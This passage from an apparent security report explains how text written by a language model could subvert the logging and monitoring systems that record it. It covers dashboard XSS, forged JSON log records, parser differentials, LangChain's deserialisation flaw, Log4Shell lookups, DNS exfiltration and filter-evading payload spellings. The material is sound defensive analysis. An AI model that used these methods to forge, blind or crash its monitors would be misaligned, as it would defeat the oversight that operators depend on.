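Many teams that run language models use tracing dashboards such as Langfuse, which store prompts and responses and display them in a browser. *CVE-2025-9910 Affecting langfuse package, versions &lt;3.112.0-r0* (2025), from the security company Snyk, reports a cross-site scripting flaw in jsondiffpatch, a JSON comparison library included with Langfuse. Snyk's *Cross-site Scripting (XSS) Affecting langfuse package, versions &lt;3.102.0-r0* (2025) covers another such flaw, disclosed about three weeks earlier. Snyk provisionally rates both as low severity. A dashboard can therefore acquire this weakness from a component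 that its developers didn't write. A model's text could trigger either flaw only if Langfuse passed that text to the faulty component.

Displaying a page can also send data out. When a page refers to an image, the browser normally fetches it from the address the page gives, without asking the reader or needing a script. If a model's text can add an image to a log page, opening the log may send a request to a server that the payload's author controls. The author then learns when someone opened the log and from which network address. A script can also read the other entries on the page and include them in its requests.

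The operator's browser can therefore provide a way around a one-way link between the model and its monitor. Even from the bare image request, an attacker learns that the text arrived and that somebody displayed it, which is feedback the link was meant to block.

Cutting the browser off from the internet closes that route, but the browser can still reach machines on the monitor's side. Browsers attach login cookies to requests automatically, so a page can sometimes make a change on another site in the reader's name. Websites guard against such forged requests by requiring a secret token or checking which site a request came from. These checks do little against a script running inside the dashboard's own page, because its requests come from the right site and it can usually read the token. The script could then do most of what the operator can do there, such as deleting log entries. Escaping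 the text before display prevents both the script and the image request.

### How many recorded flaws involve model output

Wang and colleagues collected 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 77 open-source AI projects and sorted them by cause. They classified 24 of them, or 4.5%, as failures to validate a model's output. Of these, 11 led to code or command injection, 5 to SQL injection, 4 to file manipulation, 3 to cross-site scripting and 1 to server-side request forgery.

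The number of flaws that model text could trigger is probably higher than 24. The researchers counted another 31 cross-site scripting flaws as traditional web vulnerabilities, and some of those may be in pages that display model output. They also put inefficient regular expressions, which stalled vLLM's parser, in the traditional group.

Tools for logging and operating models had 124 of the 529 flaws, an average of 11.3 per project, the highest of any component type. This suggests that monitoring tools are no safer than the rest of the software around a model. It doesn't measure how often model text can attack a monitor, because many of the flaws are ordinary problems such as missing permission checks. About two thirds of the collection came from one bug-bounty site, huntr, so the totals partly reflect where its members chose to look.

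Operators are also slow to install fixes. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly accessible AI services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Three projects accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, and one of them was Open WebUI, a chat interface that displays model output in a browser.

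## JSON escaping, structured logs and deserialisation

Many programs log each event as a JSON object on its own line, a format called structured logging, so that other programs can search the log by field. A model's message is then the value of one field. JSON's escaping rules keep the message inside that field as long as the program writing the record applies them and the programs reading the record interpret it the same way.

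### What JSON requires a program to escape

Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8259, requires a program to escape 34 characters inside a string: the quotation mark, the backslash and the 32 control characters with codes 0 to 31. A newline, for instance, becomes `\n`. A program may escape any other character as well, but it doesn't have to, and many of the others are syntax somewhere else:

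| Characters that JSON lets through | Where they may matter later |
|---|---|
| `<` and `&` | web pages |
| `$`, `{` and `}` | templates and some logging libraries |
| codes 127 to 159 | terminals, and programs that split text into lines |
| U+2028 and U+2029, the line and paragraph separators | programs that split text into lines |
| invisible characters | people, and filters that search for a word |

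JSON's list of control characters is also shorter than some others. *Strict JSON escaping*, Milkie's bug report for the database MongoDB, lists 65 control characters (codes 0 to 31 and 127 to 159), and JSON requires escaping for only the first 32. The other 33 include the code that some terminals accept in place of ESC, and U+0085, an old line-break character.

These gaps can damage a log that keeps one record per line. Python's `splitlines()` treats U+0085, U+2028 and U+2029 as line breaks. If a model writes U+2028 and the logger leaves it unescaped, the record is still valid JSON on one line, but a collector that uses `splitlines()` cuts it into two broken pieces. Python's `json` module avoids this by escaping everything outside printable ASCII by default, whereas JavaScript's `JSON.stringify()` leaves U+2028 as it is.

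### A log record built by joining strings

Suppose the backup company's application builds its log records by joining strings:

```
'{"time": "02:14", "level": "INFO", "msg": "' + text + '"}'
```

This works for `Backup finished`. But suppose the model writes `Backup finished", "checked_by": "Ana`. The first quotation mark ends the message early, and the application's own closing punctuation completes the rest:

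```
{"time": "02:14", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Backup finished", "checked_by": "Ana"}
```

The record is valid and has a fourth field that the application never wrote. A search of the log for backups that Ana checked will return this record.

A newline lets the text add a whole record. In the next message, ⏎ stands for a real newline:

```
Backup finished"}⏎{"time": "02:15", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Restore test passed
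```

The log then contains two valid lines:

```
{"time": "02:14", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Backup finished"}
{"time": "02:15", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Restore test passed"}
```

No restore test took place, but nothing in the file distinguishes the second record from a genuine one. This is called log forging. Whoever writes the text must know or guess the field names, which isn't hard if the application uses a common open-source format. Forging is easier in a plain-text log, where a newline followed by `02:15 INFO Restore test passed` is enough.

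Accidental corruption is probably far more common than forged records, because models write newlines and quotation marks all the time. An ordinary two-line message would split the log record into two fragments, neither valid JSON, and a collector that skips invalid lines would lose both.

A JSON library prevents all of this. The application gives the library three values, and the library adds the punctuation and escapes the text. For the same two messages it writes:

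```
{"time": "02:14", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Backup finished\", \"checked_by\": \"Ana"}
{"time": "02:14", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Backup finished\"}\n{\"time\": \"02:15\", \"level\": \"INFO\", \"msg\": \"Restore test passed"}
```

Each message now takes up one line and each record has three fields. The library didn't need to recognise either message as suspicious.

### What happens at the next decoding

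A logging library's JSON escaping protects a record only until another program decodes it. If an operator runs a command that prints only the `msg` field, the forged record appears on its own line on the screen. The same thing happens if a collector copies the decoded messages into a plain-text file.

A program that parses a record and writes it out again as JSON should restore the escaping, but some don't. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the JSON that 22 widely used parsers wrote back out after parsing the same texts. Two of them, json-parser and json.h, turned the six printable characters `\u001b` into a raw ESC.

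The output is then no longer valid JSON, so a later strict parser would reject the record. But seven of the 22 accepted raw control characters in their input, which the JSON standard forbids. Depending on which parsers a pipeline combines, the record may be lost, or a raw ESC may reach a terminal, which may act on it.

Code 0 caused a different problem because C programs traditionally use that character to mark the end of a string. When Möller and colleagues gave the parser cJSON the string `Visible\u0000Hidden`, it returned only `Visible`, as its documentation warns. A filter that used cJSON but passed on the original record would check only the first word, and a later program would receive both.

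### Duplicate keys and the CouchDB flaw

A joined record can also end up with two fields of the same name. If the model's text adds `"level": "DEBUG"` to a record that already has a level, the result is:

```
{"time": "02:14", "level": "INFO", "msg": "Backup finished", "level": "DEBUG"}
```

According to Bray, the names in an object should be unique, but the standard doesn't forbid duplicates and describes the behaviour of programs that receive them as unpredictable. Many parsers keep the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair. Two programs may therefore file the same event differently, one under DEBUG and the other under INFO. This is called a *parser differential*, where two programs extract different meanings from the same input.

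If the application asks for an answer in JSON, a model can do this without a carelessly joined string by writing the same key twice.

The best-known example is CVE-2017-12635, a flaw in the database CouchDB. justi.cz's *Remote Code Execution in CouchDB* (2017), by the flaw's discoverer, Max Justicz, explains how two parsers in one product came to disagree. CouchDB stores each user account as a JSON document with a list of roles, and users may not give themselves roles. The attack went as follows:

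1. Someone submitted a new account with two `roles` lists. The first list named the administrator role and the second was empty.
2. CouchDB's main parser, written for the programming language Erlang, kept both lists.
3. CouchDB passed the document to a JavaScript script that checked new accounts. JavaScript's parser kept only the last list, so the script found no roles and approved the account.
4. When CouchDB later looked up the user's roles, its Erlang code took the first list, and the user was an administrator.

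An attacker could create an administrator account in CouchDB with the text of one document, which contained only ordinary printable characters. To run commands on the server, the attacker had to send more requests as the new administrator, changing CouchDB's settings so that it started a program they chose.

CouchDB's administration page also hid the flaw. It read the account with JavaScript, so it showed an empty list of roles for a user who had full control.

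Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) lists 1.7.1 and 2.1.1 as the fixed versions. The developers changed the Erlang code to take the last value of a duplicate key, as JavaScript does. Both parsers then read the same value, but duplicate keys were still allowed, so a third program that takes the first value would read a different one.

### How often parsers disagree

CouchDB's two parsers were not unusual in behaving differently. In tests reported on seriot.ch (2016), no two of the parsers tested behaved the same on a set of JSON test files.

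JSON parsers disagree partly because the standards differ on extensions. Bray allows a parser to accept extensions to JSON, whereas TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, another standard for the same format, states that a parser should not accept anything that breaks the grammar. Some parsers accept comments, for example, so one parser may skip a key that appears between comment marks while another reads it.

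In 2021, Jake Miller surveyed 49 parsers for Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* and found seven that take the first of two duplicate keys. In a demonstration shop he built, a customer orders five items at $100 and one at $200, but the order gives the quantity of the $200 item twice, as −1 and then as 1. The cart service takes the last value, finds the order valid and forwards the original text. The payment service takes the first value and subtracts $200, so the customer pays $300 for $700 worth of goods.

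Möller and colleagues later automated the search. They ran their 22 parsers for 24 hours and collected 29,266 inputs on which some of them disagreed, then sorted the differences into classes, such as wrong numbers, missing keys and altered strings. Of the 231 pairs of parsers, 202 (87%) differed in at least one class. Many differences were minor, such as the rounding of very large numbers, but others could change what a record means. When a key ended in a full stop, a parser called frozen moved the key's contents into the surrounding object, so `{"key.": {"x": 1}}` became `{"x": 1}`.

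Even parsers that agree on valid JSON can differ on invalid JSON. Jansson and jsmn belong to a group of eight parsers that Möller and colleagues found fully compatible, but jansson rejects a string that contains a raw ESC character, while jsmn passes the character through.

*Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (Kivalo and Ginzboorg, 2026), the newest survey, tested 41 parsers from ten programming languages and two database engines. It found an exploitable discrepancy in 59.7% of parser pairs. The 87% from 2024 includes harmless differences, so the lower figure doesn't show that parsers have improved.

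Kivalo and Ginzboorg also examined about 20 open-source projects and found three ways to bypass input checks. The JSON inspection functions in HAProxy, which distributes requests among web servers, usually returned different values from those the servers extracted from the same untrusted data. The researchers also found five ways to crash or stall a program, two of which were already public. One parser crashed on deeply nested lists and objects, which a model can write using only brackets and braces.

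Two common precautions don't reliably protect against duplicate keys. A schema check, which tests whether each field has the right type and range, normally runs on the parsed object, after the parser has discarded one of the duplicates. Writing the parsed object back out and forwarding that text instead of the original removes duplicates only if the parser does. Bishop Fox found that the C++ parser RapidJSON wrote out both copies.

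Miller recommends that parsers reject duplicate keys, and some now do. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) reports that the first version of Go's JSON library keeps the last duplicate, while the second version rejects duplicates. The first version also ignores capitalisation, so it can treat `Level` and `level` as the same key when a stricter program would treat them as different keys.

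When a JSON library writes each log record and stores the model's message as a single string, the model can't add keys to the record. That risk returns when an application stores a model's JSON answer as part of the record's structure.

### LangChain's reserved key

JSON can hold text, numbers, lists and sets of named values, which Python calls dictionaries. It has no notation for a program's own objects, such as a chat message with its methods and settings. To save one, a program records the object's type and data, and later rebuilds the object from that description. This rebuilding is called *deserialisation*, and it is dangerous if outsiders can write their own descriptions.

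LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, marks its descriptions with the reserved key `lc`. A saved chat message looks like this:

```
{"lc": 1, "type": "constructor",
 "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "ai", "AIMessage"],
 "kwargs": {"content": "Backup finished"}}
```

`dumps()` and `dumpd()` write these descriptions, and `loads()` and `load()` read them. When `load()` finds an `lc` key with the type `constructor`, it looks up the class named in `id` and runs that class's setup code with the values in `kwargs`.

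An ordinary dictionary can also contain a key called `lc`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory on CVE-2025-68664, explains that `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape such dictionaries. If outside data looked like an object description, they wrote it in the same form as a real one, and `load()` then built the object.

JSON escaping couldn't prevent this, because the JSON was already correctly escaped and every parser would have agreed on its contents. LangChain had added a second layer of syntax on top of JSON, in which `lc` works like a metacharacter, and that layer needed its own escaping.

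Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, reports that it went unnoticed for two and a half years in heavily studied code. The flaw was a step missing from `dumps()`, though Cyata's researcher had been looking for mistakes in `load()`.

### How model output could reach the flaw

The flaw can only be exploited through a dictionary, so a program such as a tool-call parser must first turn the model's text into named values. A message that just contains the characters `{"lc": 1}` is harmless because it stays a string when LangChain saves and reloads it. LangChain's messages have fields for structured data, including `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. According to the advisory, the most common way to exploit the flaw is a prompt injection that controls the contents of these fields.

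The advisory lists 12 affected ways of using LangChain:

| What the application does | Affected uses |
|---|---|
| Streams events or logs while a reply is being produced | `astream_events()` version 1; `astream_log()` |
| Calls the reading functions itself | `dumps()` or `dumpd()` on untrusted data, then `load()` or `loads()`; `load()` or `loads()` directly on untrusted data |
| Remembers earlier conversations or answers | `RunnableWithMessageHistory`; the caches in the langchain-community package |
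| Stores documents | `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`; `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with byte stores |
| Loads shared or recorded material | `hub.pull`; `StringRunEvaluatorChain`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` |

Logging and event streaming are the most relevant cases for a text-only model. In both, LangChain wrote a record of the model's reply and read it back internally, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer had never called `load()` or accepted an untrusted file.

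Neither OSV nor Cyata measures how often a prompt injection would have made a model produce the right structure in the right field to trigger the flaw. The advisory's demonstration proves that the flaw existed, but it puts the dictionary directly into a Python program. Cyata withheld its full exploit to give users time to update.

### What the text achieved and what else it needed

Text that reached the flaw could make LangChain create an object using values from that text. LangChain already allowed only classes from approved packages, and Cyata found that most of these did nothing harmful when instantiated.

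The text could also cause LangChain to retrieve a secret. Applications often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system gives to a program. LangChain's format has a `secret` type that holds only the name of a key, so that nobody has to write the key itself into a saved file. When `load()` read such an entry, it replaced the name with the value of the matching environment variable. This feature, `secrets_from_env`, was on by default, so if outside text named a variable, LangChain would put its value into the rebuilt data.

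At that point the secret was still inside the application. The application itself could reveal it, for example by placing the rebuilt message history in the model's context, where the model might repeat it in a reply. This needed no new connection, but the attacker had to be able to read the reply.

Cyata also found an attack that worked even if the attacker could not see any replies. One approved class, which connects to Amazon's Bedrock model service, made a web request as soon as LangChain created an instance of it. The text could set the request's address and make LangChain put an environment variable in its headers. The attack would have failed on a server that could not connect to the attacker's address.

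One of the approved classes holds a prompt template, which can be in the Jinja2 format. Jinja2 can run Python code when a program fills in a template, but rebuilding the template object with `loads()` did not run any, so the application had to use the template afterwards. Cyata found no way to run code through `loads()` alone, although it suspected that one might exist.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* omits this condition and says the flaw lets attackers run arbitrary code. Cyata's account is more specific and comes from the people who tested it, so it is probably more reliable. Red Hat rates the severity 9.3 out of 10, and NVD rates it 8.2. The two ratings differ only on whether the damage extends beyond LangChain.

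### The fix and the flaws around it

Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain published its advisory on 24 December. NVD lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions.

The main repair adds the missing escape. When LangChain now saves an ordinary dictionary that contains an `lc` key, it wraps the dictionary in another one with the key `__lc_escaped__`. When it reads the data back, it removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. One of LangChain's own tests, as copied by Supermodel Tools, puts this harmless dictionary in a message's `response_metadata`:

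```
{"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", "id": ["x", "y"]}
```

LangChain saves it as:

```
{"__lc_escaped__": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", "id": ["x", "y"]}}
```

The test passes if loading returns the original dictionary and builds no object from it.

The wrapper's key, `__lc_escaped__`, is reserved, so a user's dictionary with that as its only key needs escaping too. Otherwise, LangChain would treat the dictionary as one of its own wrappers and strip off the outer layer. Supermodel Tools' *_validation.py*, a copy of the repaired code, shows that LangChain prevents this by adding a second wrapper. JSON writes a backslash as two backslashes for the same reason.

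LangChain also changed three defaults in `load()` and `loads()`, which limit the damage if a false description still gets through. By default, the functions now build only classes on a short allow-list, don't read environment variables, and refuse Jinja2 templates. LangChain's current documentation, *load*, still warns developers never to use these functions on untrusted data, because an allowed class can run its own setup code. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-68665, and now uses the same wrapper.

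The repair was incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) describes a second flaw, which GitLab lists as CVE-2026-44843. Some older features, including `astream_log()`, still called `load()` with the broadest allow-list, and a faulty check for secret entries left some dictionaries without the new escaping.

To exploit the older features, an attacker had to submit structured data that the application kept intact. An application that first converted its input to a plain string was unlikely to be vulnerable. An attacker could, for example, insert false messages into a stored conversation, which a model would later treat as real, without needing an outbound connection. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix the flaw, and LangChain has deprecated `astream_log()`, version 1 of `astream_events()` and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`.

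A related flaw in LangGraph, a companion framework, did allow code to run while data was being read. LangGraph saves an application's state at checkpoints, normally in a binary format called MessagePack. Debian's *CVE-2025-64439* explains that if the data contained an illegal Unicode surrogate (half of a two-part character code), MessagePack failed and LangGraph switched to a JSON format. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) adds that data in this JSON format could describe custom objects that could run arbitrary Python code when LangGraph loaded the checkpoint.

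The decoder normally replaces a raw surrogate in a model's output, but a model can write the escape `\ud800` in a JSON answer, and Python's JSON parser turns that escape into a surrogate. If an application parsed such an answer and saved the result, model text could therefore have forced the switch to the JSON format. The attacker would also have needed to get a harmful object description into the same checkpoint. Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint library no longer rebuilds custom objects from the JSON format.

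## Log4Shell and string interpolation in logging libraries

JSON escaping protects a log record in the file, but the logging library processes the message first and may interpret special syntax in it. Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, used to search every message for expressions such as `${java:version}` and replace them with computed values, a process called *interpolation*. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw disclosed in December 2021, allowed one kind of expression to make Log4j fetch a program from another computer and run it.

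### What message lookups were for

Operators set the format of a Log4j log with a layout. In the layout `%d %p %m`, Log4j replaces `%d` with the date, `%p` with the severity level and `%m` with the message. Operators can also add a *lookup*, which inserts a value from somewhere else. The word before the colon is the kind of lookup and the key after it identifies the value, so `${env:USER}` inserts the value of the environment variable `USER`. An example in Apache's Log4j manual uses lookups to put the Java version and operating system at the top of a log file, which might help someone investigate a crash.

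These uses are safe because the operator writes the layout. But Log4j also evaluated lookups in the messages. Suppose the backup company's application uses an old version of Log4j, and the model writes `Backup finished on ${java:version}`:

1. The application passes this text to Log4j as an ordinary string.
2. Log4j puts it into the layout, which gives `02:14 INFO Backup finished on ${java:version}`.
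3. Log4j searches the line for `${`, finds the closing brace, and splits the contents at the colon into `java` and `version`.
4. The Java lookup returns `Java version 17.0.1`.
5. Log4j writes `02:14 INFO Backup finished on Java version 17.0.1`.

Ducklin ran a similar test on version 2.14.1 for *Log4Shell explained*, a guide from the security company Sophos. He logged `${java:version}/${java:os}`, and only the slash reached the log unchanged.

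This is already a problem for a monitor, because the log no longer records what the model wrote. Someone reading the line above could conclude that the model had found out which version of Java the server runs, when it had only written an expression that appears in Log4j's manual.

Years before anyone reported the security flaw, Moritz Löser complained in *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely* that Log4j altered messages. He could not log the text `${date:now:buhu}` because Log4j tried to read it as a date format and reported an error. Another library, Apache Camel, used the same notation for its own purposes, so its messages could trigger lookups by accident. Löser suggested turning lookups off by default.

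In *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, Karwasz, who now heads Apache's logging projects, dates the complaint to November 2014. Karwasz says the developers classified the behaviour as a feature and added an option to disable it. Version 2.7 let operators switch off message lookups in a layout, and version 2.10.0 added a setting for the whole program, but both versions left lookups on by default.

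### The message as a template

Karwasz traces the flaw to Log4j putting the message into the layout before evaluating the lookups, so that it could no longer distinguish the operator's lookups from those in the message. The table shows what happens to the message `Hello ${java:version}` with the two steps in each order.

| Stage | Message first, as in Log4j | Lookups first |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | `%d ${sys:user.name}: %m` | `%d ${sys:user.name}: %m` |
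| After one step | `2024-02-01 ${sys:user.name}: Hello ${java:version}` | `%d piotr: %m` |
| After both steps | `2024-02-01 piotr: Hello Java version 17.0.1` | `2024-02-01 piotr: Hello ${java:version}` |

Careful programmers had no protection from this. Log4j lets them keep a fixed template separate from the values that go into it, much like a parameterised query:

```
logger.debug("User entered '{}', which is invalid", input)
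```

When a logging call passed `input` as a parameter, Log4j replaced the braces in the message with `input` and then searched the result for lookups, including any in `input`. A comment on the Apache Software Foundation's *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, the ticket for the first fix, gives this example. A linked proposal would have kept lookups in the message but disabled them in its parameters. That would have protected this call, but not an application that builds its messages by joining strings.

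Hardly anyone seems to have wanted the feature. According to the same ticket, searches of GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow had found no use of it, yet checking every message for lookups took up processor time in every application.

### From a lookup to running code

Most lookups only return a short text. The dangerous one uses the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which lets a Java program look up an object by name in a directory service. The directory may be on another machine, and programs often reach it through the LDAP protocol. An outside contributor submitted the JNDI lookup in July 2013, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry.

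Cloudflare's *Inside the Log4j2 vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021), from a company that filters web traffic, explains how the lookup worked. The attack went through these stages:

1. An application logged text containing a lookup with the prefix `jndi` and a network address as its key.
2. Log4j passed the key to the JNDI lookup. This normally added `java:comp/env/` to the front, which limits the search to the application's own settings. If the key contained a colon, as an LDAP address does, the lookup used it unchanged.
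3. Java connected to the directory server at that address and asked for the object.
4. The server's answer led Java to code for building the object, which Java loaded and ran inside the application, with the application's permissions.

The text supplied only an address. The attacker also needed a directory server at that address, a program for the server to deliver, and a logging host that could connect to the server. Hurricane Labs, a security company, says that Java's `trustURLCodebase` setting also had to allow code from remote addresses. Turning that setting off did not fully protect the host, because a directory server's response can also make Java deserialise an object using classes that the application already has. The Board cites 2019 research on this.

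The log may not show that Log4j evaluated a lookup. Ducklin pointed a JNDI lookup at a listener on his own computer, which sent back a harmless reply that Java could not use. The listener recorded a connection, but Log4j wrote the expression to the log unchanged.

The vulnerable program can also be downstream of the one that first receives the text. Cloudflare describes how a string can pass through a web server and a customer database before a Java billing system logs it, perhaps hours or days later. A model's output could take a similar route if a Python program serves the model but a Java program indexes the logs.

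There seems to be no published case of a language model's output triggering Log4Shell, but a model could easily write the exploit string, which uses only printable characters and appears in many security bulletins. If a model quoted the string from a bulletin and a vulnerable version of Log4j logged the answer, Log4j would try to connect to the address in the string.

### Four releases in December 2021

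Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. The developers worked on the fix in public, and by Karwasz's count anyone could read the patch for nine days before its release. By 9 December people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and Apache released version 2.15.0 within a day. Apache had to publish three more releases by 28 December. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* records what each one changed.

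| Version | What it changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Turned message lookups off by default; by default, limited JNDI connections to the same machine | Lookups inside context values, and ways around the connection limit (CVE-2021-45046) |
| 2.16.0 | Removed message lookups; turned JNDI off by default | Endless recursion through context values (CVE-2021-45105); LDAP, if an operator turned JNDI back on |
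| 2.17.0 | Stopped evaluating lookups nested inside runtime values; removed LDAP from JNDI | Code execution by someone who can edit the logging configuration (CVE-2021-44832) |
| 2.17.1 | Restricted JNDI in the component that writes logs to a database | Lookups in the configuration, which still work as intended |

The context values in the table are named values, such as a login name, that an application attaches to a request so that Log4j can print them with every message. An operator can print the login name with the pattern `%X{loginId}` or the lookup `$${ctx:loginId}`. Both give the same result for ordinary names, but Log4j also evaluated any lookup in the value that `$${ctx:loginId}` returned. Version 2.15.0 had stopped Log4j from evaluating lookups in the message itself, but not in values returned this way.

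Apache first rated CVE-2021-45046 at 3.7 out of 10, describing it as a flaw that could crash the program. It raised the score to 9.0 after researchers bypassed the limit on connections and ran code on several operating systems. The attack worked only if the logging layout included a context lookup, which the default layout does not. Model text could reach the flaw only if an application stored something the model wrote, such as a title for the job, as a context value.

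CVE-2021-44832 is less relevant to a text-only model because the attacker must be able to change the logging configuration, which ordinary log messages don't do.

Some early advice for people who could not upgrade was also inadequate. Apache had recommended a setting, available from version 2.10.0, that disables message lookups, and Ducklin found that it worked in his test program. Apache later withdrew the advice because some calls, including `Logger.printf("%s", userInput)`, could still evaluate lookups. Deleting the JNDI component from the library prevented remote code execution, but the remaining lookups could still crash the program or copy private values into the log.

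### Why filters missed rewritten expressions

Many organisations also set their web firewalls to block requests containing known attack strings. Cloudflare had to keep changing its rules as attackers rewrote those strings. The Board reports that security researchers shared new variants on Twitter. The strings were easy to rewrite because one lookup could contain another, and Log4j evaluated the inner one first.

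Suppose a filter rejects any text that contains `java:version`. The table shows three ways of writing the same harmless lookup.

| Text | Contains `java:version` | Text after the inner lookup |
|---|---|---|
| `${java:version}` | yes | no inner lookup |
| `${java:${lower:VERSION}}` | no | `${java:version}` |
| `${java:${env:NO_SUCH_NAME:-version}}` | no | `${java:version}` |

The `lower` lookup converts its key to lower case. In the last row, the characters `:-` introduce a default value, which Log4j uses if the server has no environment variable called `NO_SUCH_NAME`. A writer can replace any part of the expression with lookups like these, even single letters, and can nest them, so no list can contain every spelling.

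A filter could evaluate the inner lookups before checking the text, but it would have to copy Log4j's rules exactly to avoid creating another parser differential. It would also need information from the logging host, since the last example produces `version` only if the variable it looks up is unset on that host. A filter on another machine cannot reliably check this.

Rejecting text that contains `${` avoids the problem because every lookup starts with those characters, but it also blocks harmless shell scripts and templates that use them. The filter would have to run after the last decoding step because JSON allows a sender to write the dollar sign as `\u0024`.

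### What still works without a connection

Log4Shell's score of 10 reflects the danger of outsiders running code, which they could do only if the logging host could contact a directory server. Ducklin calls strict firewall rules an excellent additional protection for this reason, and the Board lists filtering of outgoing traffic among the measures that organisations used while they waited for patches. A monitor that cannot open any connections is therefore safe from the best-known form of the attack. It may still be vulnerable to others:

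| What the text could do | Connection needed |
|---|---|
| Load and run code | to a directory server |
| Send a value out | a DNS query is enough |
| Copy a value from the server into the log | none |
| Lose a log entry or crash the application | none |

DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses, is an easily overlooked way for data to leak. Ducklin nested one lookup inside another so that his computer's username became part of a server's name. When Log4j tried to find that server, it sent the full name to the domain's DNS server, which Ducklin controlled. This worked without a directory server at the address. Firewalls often let DNS queries through while blocking other traffic, so an operator who wants to isolate a monitor must also block queries for outside names.

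Even if DNS is also blocked, a lookup can still copy an environment variable into the log. Any access key in that variable stays there for as long as the operator keeps the log. A sender on the far side of a one-way link cannot read the log, but other people and programs may be able to. Operators often give more people access to logs than to passwords.

CVE-2021-45105 used the same context values as CVE-2021-45046, but needed neither JNDI nor a connection. If the layout included the value of `apiversion`, and that value contained a lookup for `apiversion`, Log4j kept replacing the lookup with a value that contained it again. Each replacement used more of the call stack's memory. When that memory ran out, the whole application stopped, because Log4j runs inside the application's process.

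Log4j had a check for such loops, as Lederfein (2021) explains in *CVE-2021-45105*. It kept a list of the lookups it was already evaluating and compared each new one with the list. However, it did not pass the list along when it began evaluating a lookup inside a value, so the check started again with an empty list. Lederfein, one of the researchers who found the flaw, crashed a test application running version 2.16.0 with a single web request.

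Even when the check worked, Log4j failed to write that log entry. Text that triggered the check could therefore prevent its own logging without causing a crash.

Version 2.17.0 passes the list along. It also stops evaluating nested lookups in text that may contain outside input, while still evaluating them in text from the configuration. The second change is more important because it addresses the design error directly.

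Apache gives CVE-2021-45105 a severity of 5.9, and Sonatype's *CVE-2021-45105* (2021), an entry in a software-security company's database, notes that it is not in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Ranking this crash below the code-loading attack makes sense for most companies, since a crashed server is much less serious than one an attacker has taken over. But the crash may be the more serious of the two for a monitor with no outgoing connections, because the code-loading attack fails there, while a crash stops the monitor from recording anything until someone restarts it. If the collector then resumes from the same unprocessed message, it may crash again.

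### Format strings and template engines

Other programs also treat outside text as a template, but usually only because of a programmer's mistake. With C's `printf`, the mistake is to write `printf(text)` instead of `printf("%s", text)`. Ducklin passed `%X %X %X %X %X` to a program that did this. One of the five numbers it printed showed where the program's code was in memory, which helps an attacker defeat the common protection of loading code at an unpredictable address.

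The corrected call is safe because `printf` does not search the inserted text for more markers. Template engines such as Jinja2 normally don't either. The Jinja2 application described earlier was unsafe only because it used the model's reply as the template.

Log4j searched for lookup expressions such as `${jndi:...}` even in values it had already inserted into a message. Programmers could fix their own `printf` and Jinja2 mistakes by passing the text as a value instead of putting it in the template. In Log4j, a value was no safer than the template, so the problem could only be fixed by changing the library.

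Log4j's `{}` markers do follow the rule, so they are still open to the programmer's version of the mistake. Karwasz warns about this in current versions. Suppose an application logs a model's reply and the time it took:

```
logger.info(text + " (took {} ms)", 340)
```

If the model writes `Replaced {} with []`, Log4j puts the number in the first pair of braces it finds:

```
Replaced 340 with [] (took {} ms)
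```

This cannot run code, but the log now records the model's text incorrectly and has lost the timing. Models that write about programming often use empty braces, so this probably happens by accident. No upgrade prevents it, because Log4j cannot distinguish the programmer's part of the joined string from the rest. The programmer has to write `logger.info("{} (took {} ms)", text, 340)` instead.

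### How many vulnerable copies remain

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" in July 2022 and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Many organisations did not know where they had Log4j, because other software packages include it, often several layers down, and Apache has no list of its users. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

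Attackers used the flaw, including in ransomware attacks in early 2022, but the Board was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It was not confident in this finding, because nobody collects complete figures and many organisations don't record such attacks.

The best long-run figures come from Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries. *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (Dark Reading, 2022) reports that 41% of Log4j downloads between 4 February and 10 March 2022 were of versions older than 2.15.0. *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* (SC Media) reports that the vulnerable share had fallen to 13% by late 2024. *Unnecessary Risk* (Sonatype, 2025) gives about the same share for 2025, roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, so progress seems to have stalled.

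Among the ten countries that Sonatype compared, the share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but 9% in the United States and 8% in Brazil and France.

Sonatype's figures count downloads, although SC Media describes its 13% as a share of active installations. The two measures can differ because an automated build system may download the same old version every day for a program that nobody uses, while a server set up in 2020 may still run a vulnerable copy without downloading anything.

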